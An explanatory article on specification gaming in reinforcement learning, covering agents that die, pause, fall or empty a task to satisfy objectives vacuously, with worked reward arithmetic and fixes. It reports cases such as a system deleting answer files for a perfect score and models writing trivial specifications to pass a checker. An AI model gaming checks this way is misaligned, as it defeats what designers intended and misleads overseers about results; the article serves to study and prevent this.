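# AI agents that meet an objective by ending themselves or defeating its purpose, and how to train against it

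## What it means to satisfy an objective vacuously

In logic, a statement about all the members of a group is vacuously true when the group has no members. If no tests ran, "every test that ran has passed" is true, and so is "every test that ran has failed." Most people who read the first sentence in a software report will assume that some tests ran, but the sentence doesn't guarantee it.

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to meet an objective, which is whatever its designers actually wrote down or measured, such as a score in a game or a set of checks on a piece of code. The agent satisfies the objective vacuously when it meets the stated terms because nothing is left for them to apply to, while doing none of what the designers wanted.

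An agent can satisfy an objective vacuously in two main ways. It can end its own run, so that no further mistakes or penalties count against it, or it can keep running and remove the thing the objective was about. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of removal from researchers who breed programs and robots by simulated evolution. In one, an automatic repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program. The score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the system arrived at a program that returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contained no two numbers in the wrong order. In another run, the system got a perfect score by deleting the files that held the target answers, a trick that modern coding agents have rediscovered.

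It helps to distinguish an agent that ends its own run from one that empties the task, because the two problems need different fixes. The first usually comes from how the objective values the time after the run ends. The second comes from what the evaluator (the program, model or person that judges the work) accepts when there is nothing to judge.

### A kind of specification gaming

Both failures are kinds of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for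 hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled the same few blocks without finishing the race.

An agent that satisfies its objective vacuously scores well because something is absent, whereas the arm and the boat score well by doing the wrong thing with the block and the track. Vacuous solutions therefore tend to be easy to find. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm may discover an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Returning an empty list, however, takes very little ingenuity.

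*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. It separates agents that exploit a flawed training signal from agents that break constraints the designers took for granted. The sorting program exploited a flawed signal. The system that deleted the answer files fits better among the agents that broke constraints, because it was able to delete files its designers needed it to leave alone.

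Many papers use "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use, where the flaw is in the task they are given. Training may well cause the behaviour seen in use, but a model can also meet a badly written task for the first time after training has ended.

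Most of the evidence on specification gaming comes from cases that surprised people. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), people typically find the shortcut after training or deployment. Vacuous solutions, however, are often simple enough that a designer could calculate their score by hand beforehand. The calculation requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error.

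### Reward, return and the end of an episode

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each state.

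The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards it collects:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Here T is the final time step. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, and the state that ends it is a terminal state. A learning agent typically goes through many episodes, each starting afresh.

Some tasks have no natural end, and then the sum can grow without limit. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with the delay:

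G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the twelfth step is worth 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1, at the start. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives two everyday reasons for discounting. People prefer to have the same reward sooner, and the future may not arrive, so a γ of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state.

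The most important convention for vacuous solutions is the one that sets the value of being finished. To treat tasks with and without an end in the same notation, Sutton and Barto represent the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. Whatever reward comes with the final move, everything after it counts as zero, so stopping is better than continuing when continuing would bring a negative total, and worse when it would bring a positive one. The theorem that an idealised agent with only negative rewards will seek its own death relies on the same zero.

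Designers often tip this balance, usually for good reasons. Suppose a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting. It gets the same return whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't encourage a faster escape. A common remedy is a step penalty, a small negative reward for every step, such as Sutton and Barto's example of −1 per step until the robot escapes. The opposite device is a survival bonus, a small positive reward for every step in operation. Their example is a cart that has to keep a pole balanced upright and receives +1 for each step on which the pole has not fallen. The bonus fits this task because the designer wants the pole to stay up.

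### A corridor with a goal and a pit

A step penalty can go wrong in a very small world. Picture an agent in a corridor. Twelve steps to its right is a goal worth +10. Two steps to its left is a pit worth −5. Reaching either one ends the episode, and every step costs c, including the last. Without discounting, the two direct routes return:

- goal: 10 − 12c
- pit: −5 − 2c

At c = 1 the goal returns −2 and the pit −7, so the agent does best to walk to the goal. At c = 2 the goal returns −14 and the pit only −9, so it does best to jump into the pit. Both return −8 at c = 1.5, and above that value the pit returns more. The penalty was meant to make the agent hurry towards the goal, but the agent can also keep the episode short by jumping into the pit after two steps, without ever reaching the goal.

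Entering the pit yields more total reward than reaching the goal once c exceeds the gap between the two final rewards (here 15) divided by the number of extra steps to the goal (here 10). A penalty that is safe in one corridor may therefore be unsafe in a longer one. If the goal were 32 steps away instead of 12, the threshold would drop from 1.5 to 0.5, and the modest penalty of c = 1 would send the agent into the pit.

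That comparison also assumes an agent that already knows about the goal. A learning agent doesn't at first, and it may wander for a long time before it reaches the +10. Suppose each episode stops after 100 steps. Until the agent has found the goal, it can in practice either wander for all 100 steps, which returns −100c, or fall into the pit, which returns −5 − 2c. The pit is better once c exceeds about 0.05. So even at c = 1, where the goal is the best choice overall, early experience favours the pit, and an agent that settles on the pit too soon may never learn that the goal is better.

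*SpecRL* (2026) reports the same kind of trap when training language models to write formal specifications, which describe what a program requires of its input and ensures about its output, for a proof checker to verify. A model can write a specification that "requires false," a condition no input meets, so any claim about the output holds vacuously. It can also write one that "ensures true," which places no constraint on the output. Either can pass the checker and so outscore a meaningful attempt that fails. A model rewarded this way might learn to prefer trivial specifications and need many updates to unlearn this preference. *SpecRL* therefore gives them zero reward, even when they verify.

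Discounting also makes an agent hurry, but unlike a step penalty, it doesn't make the pit attractive on its own. With c set to zero and γ to 0.9, the goal is worth about 3.1 at the start, the pit −4.5, and standing still 0. Walking straight to the goal is best, and it remains best for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because discounting shrinks gains and losses without changing their signs. But it also weakens the signal from the distant goal, which at γ = 0.5 is worth only about 0.005 and may be hard to learn from. Discounting also does little to counteract an existing step penalty. With γ = 0.9, the pit becomes a better choice than the goal at a c of about 1.45 instead of 1.5.

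### Adding the same amount to every reward

A designer who sees the agent jump into the pit at c = 2 might conclude that the rewards are too harsh and add 3 to the reward for each step. This turns the step penalty into a survival bonus of +1 per step. The final rewards stay at +10 and −5. The table shows the returns when only the first 100 steps count.

| What the agent does | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 2, plus 3 per step |
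|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | −2 | −14 | 22 |
| Walks into the pit | −7 | −9 | −3 |
| Wanders until the limit | −100 | −200 | 100 |
| Wanders, then enters the goal on step 100 | −90 | −190 | 110 |

The agent no longer gains by entering the pit, but it also no longer gains by reaching the goal quickly. Wandering until the time limit gives a return of 100, while going straight to the goal gives 22. An agent that can't see the clock and always makes the same move in a given square can only walk straight to an exit or never reach one, so it never finishes, because that gives the higher return. An agent that can count steps does slightly better by pacing for 88 steps and then walking to the goal just in time, for a return of 110. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, explains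 that with a fixed deadline, the best action in a given square can depend on how much time is left. The designer wanted the agent to reach the goal quickly, and neither agent does.

Adding a constant k to every step's reward changes the return by k times the length of the episode. With k = 3, the direct walk to the goal gains 3 × 12 = 36, the pit gains 3 × 2 = 6, and wandering gains 3 × 100 = 300. The designer can be sure that the ranking of policies will stay the same only when all episodes are equally long, because only then does every policy gain the same amount.

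This is easy to miss because a constant k added to every reward is harmless in tasks that never end. With discounting, it adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so no policy gains on any other. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise, and in the next exercise ask what changes in a task with episodes, such as running a maze. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts left out a condition on terminal states, without which the shift can change the best policy.

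The designer could make the extra 3 harmless by adding it at all 100 steps, including those after the episode has ended. Each row in the c = 2 column would then rise by 300. The goal would return 286, the pit 291 and wandering 100. But this restores the original ranking and the original problem, since the pit again returns more than the goal.

### The grid world of Russell and Norvig

The best-known illustration of these effects is a grid four squares wide and three high, which Russell and Norvig use to introduce decisions over time. One square is a wall, and two others are exits with rewards of +1 and −1. The agent starts in a corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Each remaining square has the same reward, normally −0.04.

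Russell and Norvig then vary that reward and work out the best policy:

- At −1.6284 or below, the agent heads straight for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1.
- Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the −1 exit on the way.
- Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no risks at all. Next to the −1 exit it will walk into a wall over and over, waiting for a slip to carry it somewhere safe.
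- Above 0, it avoids both exits and collects reward forever.

The threshold of −1.6284 corresponds to c = 1.5 in the corridor. The −1 exit is four moves from the starting corner, and the +1 exit is five. When the penalty per step is large enough, taking one fewer step and having a lower chance of detours outweigh the +1 exit's higher reward. Gao shows square by square that the agent along that edge of the grid heads for the −1 exit. The top of the range corresponds to the corridor with its survival bonus, except that here no time limit stops the agent.

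A small change to this grid also shows that a constant bonus is safe when it is given once per finished episode. Unlike a bonus given on every step, it adds the same amount to long and short routes. In the version Hahsler implements in *MDP*, the penalty applies only to moves between squares, and the final move into an exit earns only the exit's reward. Every route that finishes therefore avoids exactly one penalty of 0.04. The value of the starting corner rises from about 0.705 to about 0.745, and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

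### Extra rewards that keep the best policy

Designers often want to add rewards along the way, because an agent that hears nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. This practice is reward shaping. The boat that circled its green blocks shows the danger. There is, however, a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy alone, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

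F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state after the move. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state of high potential, it pays back when it leaves. Going round in a circle earns nothing extra, so a boat under this scheme would have no reason to keep circling.

When an episode ends, there is no next step at which to subtract the potential added on entering the final state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state, with a similar condition at a fixed time limit. The shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state. A constant bonus violates this zero-potential condition. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant k to every reward is equivalent to giving every state, including terminal states, the potential k/(γ − 1).

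If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, the starting square has a potential of −12. Each step towards the goal earns +1, for a total of 12. The first step towards the pit earns −1 and the second earns +13, because the potential jumps from −13 to zero, so the total is also 12. At c = 2, the return is now −2 for the goal and 3 for the pit. The pit is still 5 points ahead, so the agent gets better guidance along the way but still towards the same bad choice.

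If the designer forgot the rule and left the pit with a potential of −14, its distance from the goal, the pit would return −11 and the goal would return more. But that amounts to making the pit 14 points worse, which changes the objective, and it would be better to do that openly. Müller and Kudenko reach the same conclusion for tasks with a goal in general: this kind of shaping cannot create a reason to end at the goal instead of somewhere else, so the reason has to come from the original rewards. In the corridor at c = 2, raising the pit's penalty from 5 to 11 is enough.

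## Game-playing agents that die or pause

In the corridor, jumping into the pit could increase the agent's total reward because it ended the episode and stopped the step penalties. In a video game, a player who dies usually loses one of several lives and reappears earlier in the game, so an agent that dies can keep collecting points. Whether dying helps depends on where the agent reappears and how many points it can collect there.

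### Road Runner and the points on Level 1

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents learn to get themselves killed on Level 1 of the Atari game Road Runner. The player is a bird chased by a coyote, and it earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. It loses lives mainly by touching the coyote, which it can easily avoid on Level 1 by running away. But an agent that dies at a precise moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

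As an invented example, suppose the agent has three lives, the repeatable stretch of Level 1 is worth 1,000 points, and the agent's clumsy play on Level 2 earns 300 points per life. If it enters Level 2 on its first life and stays there, it finishes with 1,000 + 3 × 300 = 1,900 points. If it dies at the end of the stretch twice and enters Level 2 only on its last life, it finishes with 3 × 1,000 + 300 = 3,300. With a third death on Level 1, it would just lose the final 300 points, because no life follows. The advantage of dying shrinks as the agent gets better at Level 2, and once it can earn more than 1,000 points per life there, it does better to move on. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in.

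An agent playing the Atari game Road Runner can exploit the scoring by dying to repeat Level 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "score exploit" for maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It lists Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple random exploration finds such an exploit. On a benchmark that measures only points, this counts as good play. Later agents score far higher in Road Runner, and the strongest in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) average between about 170,000 and 450,000 points, but these scores don't show whether the agents still die to repeat Level 1.

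The Road Runner agent eats the birdseed and earns the points, so it doesn't satisfy its objective vacuously. It is more like the boat that circled the same green blocks, because dying lets it go back and collect the same birdseed again.

### A different story in the public list

Many people know the case from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna and colleagues assembled from older lists and outside contributions. It had about 60 entries in 2020. The entry for this case cites Saunders and colleagues but gives a different reason for the death than they do. It describes the agent as dying at the end of the first level "to avoid losing in level 2". The blog kottke.org repeated the sentence in *How AI Agents Cheat*.

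In the list's version, the agent dies to escape Level 2. A designer who believed this would look for something harmful on Level 2 and try to make that level less dangerous, or would penalize death more heavily. In the original account, all the agent loses by entering Level 2 is the chance to earn easier points on Level 1. Making Level 2 safer would help only if the agent could then earn more there. The more direct fix is to stop Level 1 from awarding its points twice.

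The two explanations also predict different behaviour. If the first death ended the whole game, an agent escaping a loss on Level 2 would still have a reason to die, but one returning for points on Level 1 would not. The list's wording also makes it easier to see a wish to die in such examples, as in an essay from 2026.

According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers seldom document surprising behaviour formally, so the stories circulate mainly as anecdotes and cautionary tales. They therefore obtained new first-hand reports from the scientists involved for 16 of the 26 accounts in their collection. The Road Runner entry shows why such reports are useful, since changing one clause of the account turned a way of collecting points into a way of avoiding a loss.

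### Blocking the deaths and penalising them

Saunders and colleagues came across the exploit while studying whether an agent can learn a task without ever making a mistake its overseer considers catastrophic. In Road Runner, they counted every death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the game at reduced speed. Whenever the agent chose a fatal move, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

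Without any intervention, the agent died about once every 200 frames. With the best version of the trained blocker, it died once every 10,000 frames, a 50-fold reduction. Both rates include accidental deaths, so they do not measure how often the agent used the exploit.

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that received a penalty for dying but whose actions were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. They set the penalty 15,000 points above the best return that agents achieved without oversight, so no amount of birdseed could make up for a single death and the score exploit was no longer worthwhile. The agent died much less often than one with no oversight at all, but its death rate did not appear to be approaching zero.

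Saunders and colleagues found out why a similar penalty had failed in Pong, a tennis-like game. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. The agent might have kept moving there because its choice of moves was partly random, or because further learning was overwriting what it had learned about the danger. To tell these explanations apart, they switched off the randomness and the learning in turn, and counted how many catastrophes the agent attempted per episode while a blocker prevented them.

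| How the agent chose its moves | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off the learning helped. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided catastrophes, it stopped getting the experience that had taught it to avoid them, so it had to cause new ones to relearn.

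This test covered only Pong. In Road Runner, the penalised agent got stuck at random times with a policy that made it die quickly. Forgetting could produce that pattern, but so could other kinds of unstable learning.

### The Tetris player that paused

An agent can also avoid losing by pausing the game. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. The paper is full of jokes, but the program is real. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game forever.

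The program first infers what counts as winning from a short recording of a person playing, using only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. Murphy assumed that winning always means some value going up, such as the score or the player's position in a level. The program therefore searches for bytes, or ordered groups of bytes, that tend to rise during the recording. In an ordered group, a later byte may fall if an earlier one rises, just as a level number can go from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world. The program then weights each group by how much it rose between the start and end of the recording.

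To choose its moves, the program uses the fact that a simulated console can save a game and return to it later. It works in short rounds:

1. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, called futures, which are between 50 and 800 frames long. At 60 frames per second, the longest lasts about 13 seconds.
2. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
3. It tries each possible move, plays the futures out from there, and checks how far the chosen memory values rise.
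4. It commits to the ten frames with the best prospects, replaces the worst futures, and starts again.

In Tetris, the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the pile gets too high. Murphy's program played very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably treated as progress, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a row. When the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused. It could do this because the person in the recording had used the pause button to get through the opening menus.

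Pausing Tetris is a true case of vacuous satisfaction if the goal is "do not lose", because the program can't lose while no pieces fall. But nobody had explicitly given it that goal. It was following a set of numbers that had gone up while a person was playing, and some of these seem to have been counters that rise with every frame. Murphy suggests that paused states in another game probably look like modest progress because values such as the position in the music keep advancing. If that also holds for Tetris, the pause both prevented a loss and kept some of these numbers going up.

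The public list includes two similar cases. A reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned to pass forever when it was allowed to pass. In a strategy game, programs were less likely to survive into the next generation if they lost, and several evolved ways to crash the game.

A pause can also be part of good play. In Bubble Bobble, Murphy's program was down to its last life when it paused for about a thousand frames. It rejected one set of possible futures after another until it found a good one, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy was therefore reluctant to take away the pause button, and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

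The same program sometimes died when dying was useful. Early in Bubble Bobble, it wasted lives because dying was a quick way to reach the corner where the player reappears. The public list records this as "Dying to Teleport". In Super Mario Bros., it jumped into an easy pit at the start of a level. Murphy explains that the fall set Mario back by only one screen, that the learned objective did not include the number of lives, and that the other futures probably led to no progress. The public list also includes an agent in the Atari game Q*bert that lured an opponent into following it off a cliff. Each jump earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the trick forever.

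### Curious agents and the start of the game

Being sent back to the start of a game after dying can also give an agent a reason to stay alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. An agent earned reward whenever it failed to predict what would happen next, so it gained less from returning to the familiar start than from reaching situations it didn't yet know well.

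Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a survival bonus alone is enough to teach an agent to score highly. Without the signal, a game over was just another event, which the agent had reason to avoid only if what came next was predictable.

Burda and colleagues trained game-playing agents with a reward for reaching situations they could not predict. Dying returned an agent to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it tended to avoid dying. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball breaks them, but losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. By staying alive to see new patterns, the agent also collected points. Burda and colleagues do not report death rates, so it is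 unclear how strongly the agents avoided dying.

Rewarding an agent for curiosity discourages it from dying only when it can predict what follows. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), an agent earned reward for reaching situations in which a learned model of the game was uncertain. In a game based on the Smurfs, the agent sometimes waited for an enemy to attack. The character then disappeared and the camera moved before the character came back, which seems to have made the model more uncertain and so increased the agent's reward.

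### What to check before training

A designer should first work out what the agent can earn after it dies. In the invented Road Runner example, treating each life as a separate episode removes the incentive to die, because a life that continues into Level 2 then returns 1,300 points and one that ends on Level 1 returns 1,000. But this can make an agent too cautious. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) give the example of a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If a game over ends all future reward, the player may never try. But if the score keeps counting across games, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, get a game over on purpose, and repeat this forever. They therefore estimated future score and future curiosity reward separately, counting the score only until a game over and the curiosity reward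 across games.

The designer should also decide whether a pause counts as play. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and an endless pause 0. An agent with a probability p of winning can expect 2p − 1 from playing on, so it does better to pause whenever p is below one half. A time limit doesn't change this if a stalled game still scores 0 when time runs out, but scoring the stall as a loss does. Some stalls have other causes, though. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) reports that some Atari games froze even under random play, and gives this as one of the main reasons for limiting how long a game could stay stuck. It also describes agents that stalled because they never pressed the key to start or restart a game. The paper doesn't regard this as a bug, since a general agent should learn to press the key.

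A designer who penalizes deaths needs to keep counting them long after the agent seems to have learned to avoid them. The Pong agent attempted no catastrophes once it had stopped learning and always chose its most probable move, but that isn't an option for an agent that must keep learning. To cover that case, Saunders and colleagues kept their blocker running throughout training, so that it could still stop a fatal move after the agent had forgotten the penalty.

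## Simulated robots and imitation learners that end the episode early

Designers usually end the episode and start a new one when a simulated robot falls over, so the robot can't go on scoring as an Atari agent can after it dies. Like the pit in the corridor, a fall can therefore raise the robot's total reward by cutting off further penalties.

### Why a walker may fall over or stand still

Suppose a simulated walker earns points for moving forward and pays for the effort of its motors. Early in training it walks clumsily, earning 1 point per step and paying 1.5. Standing still costs 0.2 per step, because the robot has to keep its balance. Going limp costs nothing, and the robot hits the ground after five steps, which ends the episode. Once the robot has learned to walk well, it will earn 3 points per step for the same effort of 1.5. With these invented numbers and a limit of 200 steps, the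 returns are:

| What the walker does | No bonus | Survival bonus of +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes limp and falls after 5 steps | 0 | 5 |
| Stands still | −40 | 160 |
| Walks clumsily | −100 | 100 |
| Walks well | 300 | 500 |

Walking well scores highest in both columns, but a beginner can't do it yet. Among the first three options, falling at once scores highest without the bonus, and standing still scores highest with it. The bonus adds 200 points to both standing and clumsy walking, so standing stays 60 points ahead of clumsy walking.

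A larger bonus can make standing still earn more than skilled walking if walking is risky. Suppose the skilled walker tends to fall halfway through the episode. Without a bonus, it earns a return of 150, far more than standing. But each point of bonus per step adds 200 to the return for standing and only 100 to the return for walking. If the bonus is above 1.9 per step, the robot earns more by standing still.

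### A pendulum that falls on purpose

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in a system simple enough to plot in full. A motor has to keep a pendulum balanced upright. At each step the controller receives a penalty of α² + wτ², where α is the pendulum's angle from upright, τ is the motor's torque and w sets how heavily effort is penalized. The controller always applies a torque of θα, where θ is its only adjustable number.

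The best value of θ is about −0.1, which makes the motor push against the lean just hard enough to offset gravity. There is also a false optimum near zero, which scores better than nearby values but worse than the best one. At that value, the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground, which they say is easy to produce by penalizing effort too heavily.

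A common remedy is early termination, which ends the episode as soon as the robot leaves the region the designer wants it to stay in. When Hämäläinen and colleagues ended each episode once the pendulum's angle passed 2 radians (about 115 degrees), the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position. This removed the false optimum at θ = 0, but a new one appeared at θ = 0.5. With a positive θ, the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning, so it soon passes the limit and stops accumulating penalties. Balancing still has a lower total penalty, but a learning algorithm that starts near θ = 0.5 may never find it.

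They describe three ways to remove the new false optimum. The designer can add a penalty for ending the episode, give a survival bonus on every other step, or turn the costs into rewards. The last option replaces α² with e^(−α²), which is 1 when the pendulum is upright and approaches 0 as it falls, and does the same for torque. No step then has a negative reward, so the controller can't gain by ending the episode. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest this as a default because it leaves no penalty or bonus to tune, but it slowed learning in their pendulum tests.

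### Early termination in DeepMimic

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements such as walking and backflips, using early termination and rewards that were never negative. At each step, a character received more reward the more closely its joints, hands, feet and centre of mass matched the recording. If its head or torso touched the ground, the episode ended and it received zero reward for the remaining time. This acted as a penalty because the character would otherwise have received some reward at each step.

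The researchers also trained characters without early termination, letting each episode run for the full 20 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a backflip fell from 0.791 to 0.379, and for a spinning kick from 0.848 to 0.358. The score for walking hardly changed, going from 0.980 to 0.974. Some of these characters fell over and mimed the movements while lying on the ground, which still earned part of the reward.

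Peng and colleagues give a second reason why ending the episode early helps. An agent that falls at the start of training can rarely get up, so without early termination most of its early experience consists of struggling on the floor. The neural network then uses much of its capacity on situations that don't matter for the task.

Early termination did not guarantee that a character learned the movement, though. In the successful runs, Peng and colleagues also started episodes at random points in the recording, so the character sometimes began in mid-air. When every episode began at the start of the backflip, the character still scored 0.730, but it only made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which avoided the zero reward for falling.

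### Survival bonuses and other fixes in recent robots

Robotics researchers still widely use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from human motion, gives a constant reward at each step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints the reward code for a humanoid in the simulator Isaac Gym. The code combines a penalty for energy use with a reward for staying alive and a separate adjustment for robots that have fallen.

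In the *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026), a humanoid follows a reference motion, and the episode ends if any tracked part of its body is more than 50 centimetres from its target. The reward function also penalises abrupt changes of action, pushing joints past their limits and unwanted contacts. The rewards for tracking and survival have to outweigh these penalties, or the robot could score higher by drifting off course to end the episode and avoid further penalties.

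A survival bonus has to be small enough not to become the main source of reward. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), a robot earns 2 points for each milestone it passes, plus a very small survival bonus. The bonus is enough to prevent the behaviour from degenerating at the start, while forward progress remains the main thing to learn from.

Designers can also reward the robot for moving. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) trains a small two-legged robot to walk through a maze, with a penalty for hitting walls. The robot could avoid that penalty by standing still, so it also earns 0.02 points for each step on which it moves forward faster than 5 centimetres per second. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, as much as 5,000 steps of this bonus, so the robot has little reason to keep walking around the maze to collect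 the bonus.

Some training code for legged robots instead clips each step's total reward at zero, so a total of −3 becomes 0. Falling early then can't increase the robot's reward over the episode, because no step's reward is negative. But clipping also hides differences between bad steps, since −1 and −10 both become 0. A robot early in training whose totals are all negative gets no signal that it is improving, and a robot already below zero gets no further penalty for moving worse.

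*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) multiplies its two groups of reward terms instead of adding them. Most of the terms are exponentials that shrink towards zero as an error or effort grows. Excessive effort therefore reduces the reward but usually doesn't make it negative, and a worse step still gets a lower reward than a bad one.

These fixes all address falls before the task is done, but a robot can also fall just afterwards. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a humanoid trained only to reach a target quickly would lunge at it and fall on arrival. Nothing after arrival affected its score. The fix was to count how long the robot stayed at the target, so that touching it and leaving at once no longer counted as success.

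### Learning a reward from an expert

Because it is hard to write a good reward for a robot, researchers sometimes have it learn from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. For each state and action, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the action came from the expert. The agent earns more reward when D is higher, so it learns to take actions that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

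The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward, and the formula can create a reason to end the episode or to prolong it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared several. With natural logarithms, three common formulas give these rewards per step:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
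| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give more reward for moves that look like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus, and the agent gets some reward on every step even when it imitates badly. By contrast, log D is never positive and works as a step penalty. The state after the episode ends is worth zero by convention, so −log(1 − D) encourages the agent never to finish, while log D encourages it to end the episode early.

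### The three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues show how the positive formula goes wrong in a task with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the middle. From the middle, it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The expert reaches the goal in two moves. An agent that goes back once before finishing makes four.

The best possible classifier compares how often each move appears in the two records. The move from start to middle makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's moves, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 for that move. The formula −log(1 − D) then gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0.

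With a discount rate γ of 0.99, the two routes return:

- the expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- the route with one loop: 0.69 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent scores higher than the expert by wasting two moves. If the rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would return about 35. The expert's route would return more than the route with one loop only if the first move earned less than (1 − γ²)/γ times as much as the move to the goal. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 2%, but here the first move earns 63% as much.

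With log D, the agent goes straight to the goal in this task because every extra move adds a penalty and reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. It would do so even if it had learned nothing from the expert. In a task where the expert's skill lies in staying upright, the same formula leads the agent to fall so that the episode ends early.

### A good score without any imitation

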